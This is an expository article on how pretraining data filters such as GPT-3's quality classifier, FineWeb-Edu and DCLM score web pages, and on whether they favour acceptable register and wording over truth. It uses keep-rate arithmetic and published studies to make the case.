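# Whether Quality and Toxicity Filters on Pretraining Data Select for Acceptability over Truth

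## What pretraining filters do, and how to tell truth from acceptability

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict the next word. Much of that text comes from the web, and developers discard most of the web pages they collect before training begins. They choose which pages to keep with filters, programs that test or score each page. Filters tend to keep pages that resemble reference works, textbooks or edited news, and to drop pages that look like spam, pornography or abuse. The text that remains is not necessarily truer than the text it came from, because a filter can keep a polite page that is wrong and drop a correct forum post that is badly spelled and full of swearing.

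The usual source of pretraining text is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a small nonprofit has been building since 2008. The August 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 model behind the first ChatGPT, drew more than 80% of its training text from the archive. Baack, who interviewed Common Crawl's staff, adds that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, and that developers never train on it raw.

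Most of what these filters remove is mundane rather than offensive. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) lists navigation menus, advertisements, template text and duplicated material among the contents of a typical crawl. Offensive pages are a much smaller part. A 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano, cited in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages and sexually explicit content on about 2%.

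### The order of a typical pipeline

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model of the same name, gives document counts for nearly every step of its data processing. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. It first extracted the readable text from each page's HTML, then filtered the pages with heuristics, or rules of thumb. A list of web addresses screened out known spam and adult sites, and further rules removed pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves heavily or contained stock spam phrases. A small language-detection model kept only pages with English text. After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remained.

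Deduplication then removed exact copies, which made up two-thirds of the remaining documents. The institute also removed near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, and long passages that recurred across pages. This left 9.7 billion documents.

The institute applied a quality classifier only after these steps. This small model scores a page by how closely it resembles a reference set, which is a collection of texts its makers supply as examples of good writing. For Olmo 3, the reference set consisted of question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations, and the counter-examples were ordinary web text. The institute sorted pages by topic and score, dropped the low-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In one example it gives, it discards the bottom 40% of a topic and uses the top 5% seven times. About 3.15 billion distinct web documents reached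 the final training mix, roughly one in eighty of those at the start.

Some developers add a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, insulting, obscene or threatening. The best known is Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and lets the user choose the cut-off. Toxicity filters are less common than quality filters. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists seventeen well-known models, all of which had some kind of quality filter and four of which had a toxicity filter.

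The order of the steps varies between developers, though *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies before screening web addresses, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company Reflection also removed exact copies first, which cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion. Reflection then separated mathematics, code and science pages, because the standard rules of thumb would have deleted 80–88% of the text in its finished technical collections. A page of equations breaks rules written for ordinary prose. On general English pages, after deduplication, Reflection's rules of thumb removed 68% of the text, and its quality classifier removed 55% of what was left.

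### Kinds of filter

Longpre and colleagues sort filters by what they define. The simplest detect unusable text through features such as sentence length and repetition. A negatively defined filter specifies what to remove and treats everything else as fit for use. For example, a blocklist, a method Google's C4 corpus made famous, removes any page that contains a listed word. Toxicity classifiers are also negatively defined. A positively defined filter specifies what to keep and removes the rest. A quality classifier, for instance, keeps pages that resemble its reference set. The two types can treat unusual pages differently. A rambling but polite personal memoir passes a blocklist but may fail a quality classifier because it resembles nothing in the reference set.

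Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports for measures against harmful content and found a wider range of methods. Some developers trained only on sources they already trusted, such as Wikipedia and books. Others followed links that Reddit users had upvoted, blocked whole websites, or brought in human reviewers. Several reports, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no such measures, and Google's Gemma report covers them in a few general sentences. Outsiders can therefore study filtering mainly by using open corpora or by rebuilding filters from published descriptions.

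These filters measure form, topic and language. Reflection's list includes the number of words on a page, their average length, the share of words in capitals, the share of repeated phrases, a count of blocked terms and the probability that the page contains substantive mathematics. An accurate article about vaccines and a fluent article full of invented side effects could score the same on all of these. A quality classifier can separate true pages from false ones somewhat better if the two tend to use different words, but it learns that difference only as a by-product of learning what its reference set looks like.

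### The three parts of acceptability

Acceptability means conformity to the social expectations of text. For pretraining filters it has three parts, which often occur together and can come apart.

The first part is register, the style and form of a text. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, take the term from corpus linguistics, where it means "situationally characterized text varieties", and sort web pages into registers such as news, how-to instructions, discussion forums, opinion, interviews and song lyrics. The second is inoffensive wording, which means the absence of slurs, swearing, insults and sexual terms. The third is conventional claims, those that most readers, or most institutions with authority on the subject, already accept.

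An encyclopedia entry today that says a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers uses a respectable register and clean language, and its claim is undisputed. A patient who makes the same claim on a forum, and calls a former doctor a moron for having blamed stress, fails on register and language, though the claim is still conventional and true. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stress and acid, a soberly written paper about the bacterium met expectations of register and language but contradicted accepted opinion.

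Quality classifiers respond mostly to register, because that is what the texts in their reference sets have in common. Blocklists and toxicity classifiers respond to wording. No standard step checks claims against received opinion, but a filter could still remove unconventional claims indirectly if they appear mostly on blocked sites or in registers that the reference set leaves out. Reflection tested its quality classifier on a small set of hard cases, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects, where the register counts in a document's favor and the topic counts against it.

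The names of the filters blur these distinctions. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that researchers often leave "quality" undefined, and argue that any quality filter implies a value judgement about which text should be included. Longpre and colleagues use "toxic" or "quality" to describe a document that triggers the relevant classifier, regardless of how a human reader would judge it. Baack relays a warning that aggressive filtering can favour pages that share the surface features of good text but lack its substance.

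### Claims, pages and sources

Truth is no easier to define than quality. *SciLander* (2022) distinguishes three levels at which researchers assess it: the claim, the article and the source. A claim is a single statement that a fact-checker can judge, and a source is a whole outlet or website. An article, or any other page, may contain both accurate and inaccurate claims, so a verdict on a page has to summarise them. A page counts as true if its main claims are true, and the truth share of a corpus is the share of its pages that meet this standard. The measure makes sense only for pages that make claims worth checking, which song lyrics and shop listings often don't.

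Filters act on pages, so the page is the natural level for a test. Most studies use sources instead, because judging claims or pages requires people to label very large numbers of them, while ratings of outlets already exist. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses scores for 11,520 news domains that an earlier project merged from six fact-checking databases. A researcher can match the web address of every page in a corpus against such a list in an afternoon. *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) explains that it rates sources to avoid the difficulty of judging individual articles.

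Source reliability, a fact-checker's rating of a whole outlet, is thus a proxy for the truth of the outlet's articles and can't establish whether a particular article is true. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) treats an outlet as having a probability distribution over its articles that captures how likely each is to contain misinformation. An unreliable outlet may still publish accurate football results and weather reports every day, while a reliable one makes mistakes and may be weaker on some subjects than on others. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) acknowledges that the outlet ratings it relies on may miss variation by topic.

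A harder problem is that the ratings themselves reward some forms of acceptability. *Flow of online misinformation during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) describes a rating tool that combines nine criteria into a score out of 100, with 60 as the minimum for a reliable source. Some criteria concern accuracy, such as whether the outlet regularly publishes false news or corrects its errors. Others concern transparency, such as whether readers can find out who owns the site and can tell advertisements from articles. These are good practices, but they are also typical of established publishers. A filter that selected only for the prose style of established publishers would therefore agree with such ratings to some extent, even if it did not measure accuracy at all.

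Finally, outlet ratings of this kind cover news sites, so they are of little use for discussion forums, personal blogs and patient groups, where one would expect true statements in poor register to be most common. This gap is large, since discussion forums accounted for about 314 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the web corpus that Myntti and colleagues sorted, compared with about 404 billion for news.

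### The keep-rate test

The effect of a filter on truth depends on two numbers. The keep rate of true pages is the share of true pages that survive the filter, and the keep rate of false pages is the corresponding share of false ones. Suppose a corpus has *T* true pages and *F* false pages, so that the odds of truth are *T* ÷ *F*. The filter leaves *T* times the first keep rate and *F* times the second. Dividing one by the other gives:

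**odds of truth after filtering = odds before × (keep rate of true pages ÷ keep rate of false pages)**

A filter selects for truth only if the ratio in brackets exceeds one. If the ratio equals one, the truth share stays the same, and if it is below one, the truth share falls. We therefore can't judge a filter's effect on truth from how many pages it deletes overall, or from how many true pages it deletes, without also knowing how many false pages it deletes.

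The same formula applies to every step of a pipeline. Deduplication raises the share of true pages if false pages have more copies than true ones, and lowers it if they have fewer. The ratios of successive steps multiply if each keep rate is measured on the pages that reached that step. When a developer repeats high-scoring pages, as the Allen Institute did, the keep rate becomes the average number of copies per page.

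A study that rates outlets measures a slightly different ratio, the keep rate of pages from reliable outlets divided by the keep rate of pages from unreliable ones. If reliable outlets publish true pages more often, and the filter keeps true and false pages at the same rate within each group of outlets, the ratio for true and false pages is closer to one than the ratio for outlets, because each group contains both kinds of page. Outlet figures cannot show whether the filter responds to something connected with truth within outlets.

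Suppose a corpus has 100,000 pages, and a filter drops 90% of the offensive pages and none of the inoffensive ones.

| Invented corpus | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True and inoffensive | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| True and offensive | 5,000 | 500 |
| False and inoffensive | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| False and offensive | 5,000 | 500 |
| **All pages** | **100,000** | **91,000** |
| **Truth share** | **80%** | **about 83%** |

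The filter keeps 75,500 of 80,000 true pages (94.4%) and 15,500 of 20,000 false pages (77.5%). The ratio of these rates is about 1.22, so filtering raises the odds that a page is true from 4 to about 4.87, and the share of true pages from 80% to 83%. But it also removes 90% of the offensive true pages, so it raises average truth while deleting most of one class of truths.

The filter in this example never assessed truth. It kept a tenth of the true offensive pages and a tenth of the false ones. The share of true pages rose only because half of the offensive pages were false, compared with a sixth of the inoffensive ones. If 9,000 of the 10,000 offensive pages had been true, and the corpus as a whole still 80% true, the same filter would have lowered the share of true pages to 79%.

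### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The hypothesis that filters select for acceptability over truth has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that filters lower the share of true pages in the corpus, which means the keep-rate ratio is below one. If a filter responds only to acceptability, this requires the pages it removes to be true more often than the pages it keeps. That condition is hard to meet because so much of the rejected material is spam.

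The weak form is that filters ignore truth and remove some true claims because of how they are written. This can be true even with a ratio above one, as the invented corpus shows, so counts of true and false pages alone cannot settle it. A direct test is to keep the claim the same, vary the register or wording, and see whether the filter's decision changes.

Removing a page also does not always remove its claims from the corpus. If a profane forum post and a textbook both explain how a vaccine works, the explanation remains after the post is filtered out. The loss is greatest when the people who know something write about it only in a style that filters reject, as when patients describe a drug's side effect on a forum before any journal has reported it.

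## GPT-3's quality filter and its test against news reliability

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it filtered its web text with a quality classifier and published a short description of the method. Google, Meta and several open projects soon built filters using the same approach. In 2022, researchers rebuilt OpenAI's filter and found no detectable difference between its scores for articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. No later quality filter seems to have gone through the same comparison, so conclusions about whether these filters favor reliable news depend heavily on this one test.

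### How the filter worked

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report that lightly filtered web text tended to be worse than curated collections. They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl's 2016 to 2019 archives down to 570 gigabytes.

OpenAI built the reference set for GPT-3's quality filter from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. For contrast, it used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, an ordinary sample of the web. Nobody had labelled these pages as bad, and some must have been news reports or encyclopedia entries.

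A program then turned each document into a list of numbers. It split the text into words, assigned each word to one of a fixed number of slots, and counted how often the words in each slot occurred. This discarded the order of the words.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting items into two classes, gave each slot a weight. Words more typical of the reference set get positive weights, and words more typical of the general web get negative ones. For a page with count *c* in each slot, the score *s* follows from a sum:

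**log(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) = constant + sum of (weight × *c*) over all slots**

The score lies between 0 and 1. OpenAI did not apply a fixed cut-off to it. For each page a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small values and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. With the settings OpenAI used, the chance of survival works out as:

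**chance of keeping a page = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹**

The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1 and has a 1 in 512 chance of keeping one with a score of 0. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the reference set. They judged the filter by how well models trained on the filtered data predicted text from other collections, which does not measure accuracy.

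The filtered pages supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Most of the rest came from the same kinds of source as the reference set. Training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but covered less than half of the filtered pages.

### The score as a ratio of likelihoods

Suppose the classifier learns from equal amounts of reference text and web text. Let *p*_ref(*x*) be the probability of finding the text *x* in the reference set and *p*_web(*x*) the probability of finding it on the general web. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that *x* came from the reference set is:

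**score(*x*) = ½*p*_ref(*x*) ÷ (½*p*_ref(*x*) + ½*p*_web(*x*)) = *p*_ref(*x*) ÷ (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))**

This is the score a perfect classifier of this type would give, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) note in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Combined with OpenAI's rule for keeping pages, it gives these chances of survival:

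| Likelihood in the reference set compared with the web | Score | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 0.99 | 92% |
| 10 times as high | 0.91 | 46% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 2.6% |
| One tenth as high | 0.09 | 0.3% |

The formula scores a document by its word counts and has no term for whether its claims are true. If an encyclopedia-style article says that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, changing the year to 1959 makes its main claim false, but the word counts differ only by one fewer "1969" and one more "1959". The sum in the first formula changes by the difference between the two words' weights, which should be small because both years appear often in encyclopedias and history books. If the weight of "1959" is 0.02 lower and the original article scored 0.881, the false version scores 0.879. A classifier that counts single words also gives "Germany invaded Poland"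 and "Poland invaded Germany" the same score.

A perfect classifier would do only somewhat better. The wrong year is rare both in the reference set and on the web, so *p*_ref and *p*_web are both lower. If the wrong year is 1,000 times rarer than the right one in the reference set and 500 times rarer on the web, the ratio of *p*_ref to *p*_web halves, and a score of 0.88 falls to about 0.79. A false claim greatly lowers a page's score only when it is common on the web and nearly absent from the reference set. The stock phrases of miracle-cure advertising may meet that condition, but a wrong date in a sober article does not.

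### Which texts served as references

Later developers kept the method and changed the reference set. Longpre and colleagues set several of the choices side by side.

| Model or corpus | Reference set | How pages survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia, books | Random draw favouring high scores |
| The Pile (2021) | Reddit-linked pages | Random draw favouring high scores |
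| GLaM (2021), PaLM (2022) | Wikipedia, books, a few selected websites | Random draw favouring high scores |
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages that Wikipedia cites as references | Yes-or-no decision |

Developers often set a filter's strictness for reasons that had little to do with their view of quality. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open corpus of the same name, used a more lenient version of OpenAI's rule that kept 24% of pages, because that produced the amount of text needed. OpenAI's own setting would have kept 6%. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a model of that name, let some low-scoring pages through to limit the damage from systematic biases in the classifier. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) trained models on text filtered at six levels of strictness and found that very strict filtering made them worse at ordinary language tasks.

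Gururangan and colleagues examined the contents of such reference sets. In OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents. The most common domains include the BBC and the New York Times, but also the blogging platforms Tumblr and Blogspot, and sports and technology news sites. OpenAI never identified the books it used, but in Books3, a large collection of copyrighted e-books that other developers used, the most frequent authors write romances, mysteries and children's stories. A substantial part of a reference set like this is therefore fiction, so a page can score higher because it resembles a novel.

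### The comparison of reliable and unreliable news

OpenAI had released neither its classifier nor its data, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from the published description. They sampled 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3 as the reference set, and 240 million words from the September 2019 Common Crawl as the contrast. They tried 100 random combinations of settings, and the resulting classifier told the two sets apart with 91.7% accuracy on documents it had not seen.

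To measure reliability, they used a list that Baly and colleagues compiled in 2018 from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for factual reporting and political leaning. They chose popular outlets from across the range, downloaded 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and scored every article.

The filter's scores for articles from highly rated and unreliable outlets had almost the same distribution. If the filter tracked reliability, articles from the highly rated outlets should have scored higher. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a *p*-value of 0.085. This means that if the distributions were really the same, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The filter also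 rated many articles from unreliable outlets as high quality.

### What did change the scores

The reliability test was a small part of a larger study, which mainly used 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. For 10,000 opinion pieces from this collection, Gururangan and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a piece changed its score when the other features stayed the same.

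| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Trump and the 2016 election as topic, compared with food | +35 points |
| Sports as topic, compared with food | +25 points |
| Music as topic, compared with food | +11 points |
| Twice the length | +9 points |
| Any first- or second-person pronoun | −5 points |

A point here is a hundredth of the scale from 0 to 1. Small changes matter because under OpenAI's rule, a page's chance of being kept rises steeply with its score. For a page with a score of 0.50, losing five points cuts that chance by about a quarter, and gaining 35 points raises it elevenfold. As far as anyone knows, an essay on the election was no more accurate than one on the school canteen, but its subject was one that the news sites in the reference set cover heavily.

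The penalty for pronouns is more directly relevant to truth, because people who report a drug's side effects or a dispute with a landlord from their own experience can hardly avoid writing "I".

School location and wealth had smaller effects. Newspapers from larger schools, urban areas, and areas with more college graduates and higher home values scored somewhat higher. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score about one point higher, and newspapers in wholly urban counties scored about seven points higher than those in wholly rural ones. These and the other school characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The slight disadvantage for rural school papers matters for truth because they may carry the only written account of a local flood or closure.

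The researchers also used the filter to score 12,100 graded essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The correlation between grades and filter scores was only 0.12, so grades explain less than 2% of the variation in filter scores. The essay question predicted the filter score far better. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are were much more likely to pass the filter than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experience. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the filter scored non-fiction and novels higher than poetry and plays.

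These results fit the formula well. Topic, length, pronouns and genre all affect which words a page contains. An examiner's grade depends partly on how coherent the argument is, and word counts measure that poorly, if at all.

### How much the reliability result can show

Failure to find a difference does not prove that there is none, but the sample sizes limit how large the difference was. With 9,900 and 7,700 articles, a *p*-value of 0.085 corresponds to a largest gap of about 1.9 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. Whatever the cut-off, the share of articles above it would have differed by no more than about two points between reliable and unreliable outlets. The same limit holds for OpenAI's random rule, since an article's chance of being kept rises steadily with its score.

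If the rule kept 40% of articles from unreliable outlets, a difference of up to two percentage points in either direction would put the ratio of the two keep rates, as used in the keep-rate test, between about 0.95 and 1.05. If it kept 5%, the same difference would allow a ratio as high as 1.4. News tends to score well, so the narrower range is more plausible, at least for a filter as strict as OpenAI's.

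The calculation treats the articles as independent, but articles from the same outlet share subjects and a house style. The 17,600 articles, which come from a limited group of outlets, therefore carry less information than the same number drawn from a wider range. A different selection of outlets might have produced a larger gap in either direction.

The ratings raise a separate difficulty because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, readers are more inclined to trust news that matches their politics. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) describes Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating as combining factual accuracy, bias, and traffic or longevity. The 2022 study used the site's narrower rating of factual reporting, which doesn't reward an outlet for being old or widely read. Even so, researchers have to choose which outlets to count as unreliable. In the data used by *Reliability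 Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), the unreliable group has 166 outlets without those with mixed records and 487 with them.

Rating outlets rather than individual articles also makes any preference for true articles look smaller. Suppose that 90% of the articles from highly rated outlets are true and 60% of those from low-rated outlets are, and that the filter's chance of keeping an article depends only on whether it is true. The gap in keep rates between the two groups of outlets is then three tenths of the gap between true and false articles. A difference of 1.9 points between outlets could therefore reflect a difference of about six points between true and false articles. That would still be a weak preference for truth compared with the 35 points by which the filter's scores vary with topic.

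A larger limitation is that every article in the test was news. Unreliable news outlets write headlines, quote officials and report on politics much as reliable ones do, so the comparison held register nearly constant. The test shows that the filter barely distinguishes reliable from unreliable text within that register, but it doesn't establish the same for the whole web, where the choice is often between a news report and an advertisement for pills.

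Suppose a corpus has 1,000 news-like pages, of which 800 are true, and 1,000 spam pages, of which 300 are true. A filter keeps 40% of the news-like pages and 1% of the spam, without regard to truth within each group. This leaves 410 pages, of which 323 are true, so the share of true pages rises from 55% to 79%. Overall, the filter keeps true pages at about three times the rate of false ones, although the rates are equal within each group. A filter could therefore fail the 2022 test completely and still raise the share of true pages in a corpus. Whether GPT-3's filter did so depends on how much of the text it rejected made claims and how many of those claims were false, which nobody has measured.

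### Edited text as an indirect signal of truth

Likeness to a reference set plausibly carries some information about truth. Wikipedia asks its editors to cite published sources, and other editors remove unsourced statements. Newspapers check their copy and print corrections. This work leaves marks on the text, such as named sources, exact dates, attributed quotations and a measured tone, which most spammers don't make the effort to produce. A classifier that learned to recognise these marks would favour pages whose writers had probably been more careful.

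LLaMA's reference set is the best version of this idea. It consists of pages that Wikipedia cites, which editors chose because they support particular statements, so a plain government table or a badly designed university site can qualify.

The filter's weakness is that a page can resemble Wikipedia or a newspaper without following their editing and sourcing rules. The low-rated outlets in the 2022 test resembled other news outlets but had worse records of accuracy, and the filter scored them like the rest. LLaMA's filter has the same weakness because its classifier accepted pages with wording similar to that of cited pages, whether or not an editor had cited them.

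Another problem with GPT-3's reference set is that much of it was selected by Reddit votes. Three upvotes show that a few people found a link interesting, funny or agreeable, but nothing required them to check whether it was true. Wider popularity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) counts 15 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited on the web. The votes do screen out most spam, since few people upvote a page of keywords, and this probably makes the Reddit-linked pages more accurate than the average web page. But the votes do little to separate good reports from popular false ones.

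### Later filters and the missing retest

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to the 2022 study. The researchers collected pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, then ran the rebuilt classifier with several reference sets, including GPT-3's mixture and the Wikipedia-cited pages used for LLaMA. For each version, they identified the sites whose pages scored in the top and bottom tenths. If scores were unrelated to a site's subject, about 10% of each subject's pages would fall in each tenth.

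Sites about news and media ranked highest under both reference sets, with 27% of their pages in the top tenth for GPT-3's mixture and 28% for LLaMA's. Switching from Reddit's and Wikipedia's own text to Wikipedia's sources therefore did not remove the preference for news. A large group of personal blogs ranked low, with 16% of their pages in the bottom tenth for GPT-3's mixture and 21% for LLaMA's. When Lucy and colleagues used Wikipedia alone, research and universities moved to the top.

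The same study shows what kind of knowledge such a preference can exclude. Under GPT-3's mixture, 33% of pages from home inspectors' websites fell into the bottom tenth, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Many of these pages are presumably advertisements, but home inspectors also use their websites to write down some of what they know about damp, wiring and roofs.

Individuals' websites scored higher than organisations' under every filter that Lucy and colleagues tried, partly because many organisations run shops whose pages list products. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. Among sites on the same subject, organisations still scored lower under every filter except the one that used LLaMA's reference set. Longer pages generally scored higher, and organisations' pages tended to be shorter. The filters thus favour continuous prose as well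 as formality, so a long personal essay can score well. The study measured subjects, occupations and places, and did not rate any page for truth.

Meanwhile, developers moved away from GPT-3's reference set. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several reference sets, including an approximation of GPT-3's, and chose a combination of chatbot-style instructions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Votes helped select the forum answers, so the filter still depended partly on popularity. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) scored pages for educational value instead of likeness to a reference set. The researchers in both projects compared filters by the resulting models' benchmark scores. Those scores can rise because a corpus covers exam subjects, and they do not measure how many of its pages are false.

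By 2026 some developers had begun to assess different aspects of quality separately. *propella-1* (2026) argues that a single score loses information, and labels each document with 18 separate properties, such as depth of reasoning and commercial bias. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores a page's factual accuracy separately from how engaging and how well structured it is as a lesson, and requires the page to reach the middle of the range on all three. A model assigns the accuracy score by reading the text in short chunks, and could be responding either to errors or to the sober tone that GPT-3's filter rewarded.

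Repeating the 2022 comparison with existing data could help to tell these apart. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* assembled 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, 100 each at low, medium and high credibility. Current classifiers could score these articles, although the labels would again describe outlets. Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news, also scores individual articles for reliability, and *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) sorted its ratings into four classes, from most unreliable to most reliable. With labels like these, researchers could compare articles of different reliability from the same outlet, which share a house style.

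## FineWeb-Edu and the effect of rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

Many recent corpora rely on a quality classifier that grades pages for educational value. The best known comes from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024. In 2026 two researchers in Warsaw had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to keep every fact. The rewritten pages scored higher on average under FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones. This test changed the register while keeping the content roughly the same, whereas the 2022 test of GPT-3's filter compared articles that shared a register but differed in reliability.

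### From a written rubric to a filter

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face filtered from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes how the company selected it. Hugging Face sampled 460,000 pages from one snapshot and had Llama 3, a large model from Meta, grade each from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. Grading the whole corpus this way would have cost far too much, so the company trained a small model to predict Llama 3's grades. Running the small model over FineWeb still took 6,000 GPU hours.

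The small model has two parts. An existing embedding model turns a page *x* into a list of numbers, *e*(*x*), and gives similar lists to texts with similar content and language. Hugging Face left this part as it was and trained only the second part, a linear regression that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

**score(*x*) = constant + *w* · *e*(*x*)**

The company fitted the weights *w* on 410,000 of the grades and checked them on the other 50,000. It rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with a 3 or higher, so a raw score just above 2.5 was enough. On the held-out pages, the small model's selections matched Llama 3's with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of pages selected by the small model that Llama 3 had also graded 3 or higher with the share of pages graded 3 or higher by Llama 3 that the small model also selected. The filtered corpus had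 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

The embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens at once, or roughly 400 words. Unless a developer splits up longer pages, the classifier scores only their opening, so a false statement further down can't affect the score.

Developers still use both the corpus and the rubric. *EngGPT2* (2026), a model report, lists FineWeb-Edu among the model's training data. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies the original rubric to other languages, adding only a mention of the page's language. In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Su, Kong and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA had two other large models grade the same 460,000 pages for educational value and trained a small classifier on each set of grades.

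### What earns a point

The FineWeb-Edu rubric is additive, so the grading model goes through five criteria and gives a point for each one that the page meets.

| Point | What the page needs |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information relevant to education, even among advertisements |
| Second | Educational matter, though the page may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent |
| Third | Coherent text, fit for teaching, that introduces concepts from school curricula |
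| Fourth | Substantial teaching content in a clear, consistent style, like a textbook chapter, at grade-school level or below |
| Fifth | Detailed reasoning and thorough insight in an easy style, with nothing complex or off the subject |

No point in the rubric depends on whether a page's statements are true, whether it cites sources or whether experts would agree with it. The description of every point after the first mentions style and organisation, and the third and fourth use textbooks as a model.

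Llama 3 may still have given lower scores to pages with obvious errors. It can recall many facts, and a page that describes the Sun as orbiting the Earth is clearly unfit for teaching astronomy. But its instructions did not include checking for errors, and the small classifier could learn to score such pages lower only to the extent that the embedding distinguishes them from accurate ones.

Rubrics for human graders can also leave out accuracy. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier trained on 25,000 web pages that paid annotators had sorted into high, medium and low quality. A high-quality page had to be grammatical, coherent, properly punctuated and useful. A page with any profane, lewd or toxic content counted as low quality whatever its other merits. These criteria cover two parts of acceptability, register and inoffensive wording, but not accuracy, which some later rubrics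 include.

### DCLM's taste for explanations

*DataComp-LM* describes DCLM, a corpus released in the same month as FineWeb-Edu. DCLM's developers still used GPT-3's method of comparing pages with a reference set. Their set combined chatbot-style instructions from OpenHermes 2.5, which includes model-written answers, with answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. A classifier scored each page by its words and pairs of adjacent words, and the developers kept the top-scoring 10%.

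Models trained on the selected pages averaged 41.0 across 22 tests, compared with 37.5 when the reference set imitated GPT-3's and 35.7 when it was Wikipedia alone. The most effective reference set was written in the style of someone patiently answering a question. The method does not check whether those answers, written by a chatbot or Reddit users, are correct.

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters disagree about most of the pages that at least one of them rates as high quality. Su and colleagues ran both on one Common Crawl snapshot and found 11.4 million such pages. Only 10% passed both filters, while 35% passed only FineWeb-Edu and 54% only DCLM. The DCLM filter therefore chose 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu chose. It selects about 11% of text in general, so the agreement is roughly twice what chance would produce.

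Two reliable measures of the same property would agree much more often. The low overlap means that whether a true page survives depends heavily on which idea of quality the developer adopted. One or both filters may still respond to accuracy, because each keeps only a small share of pages from the top of its own ranking. NVIDIA responded by running DCLM's classifier alongside its own two and giving each page the highest of its three ranks. This raised the share of text rated high quality to 25%, from between 9% and 14% for each classifier alone, and it lets pages in more than one register qualify.

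### The rewriting experiment

Warsaw researchers Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) drew 100,000 pages at random from FineWeb for *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They had Qwen 2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, rewrite each page in Wikipedia's style. They instructed it to include every fact, add none, keep exact dates, places and names, change only style and formatting, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and NVIDIA's two classifiers.

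| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA, trained on Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

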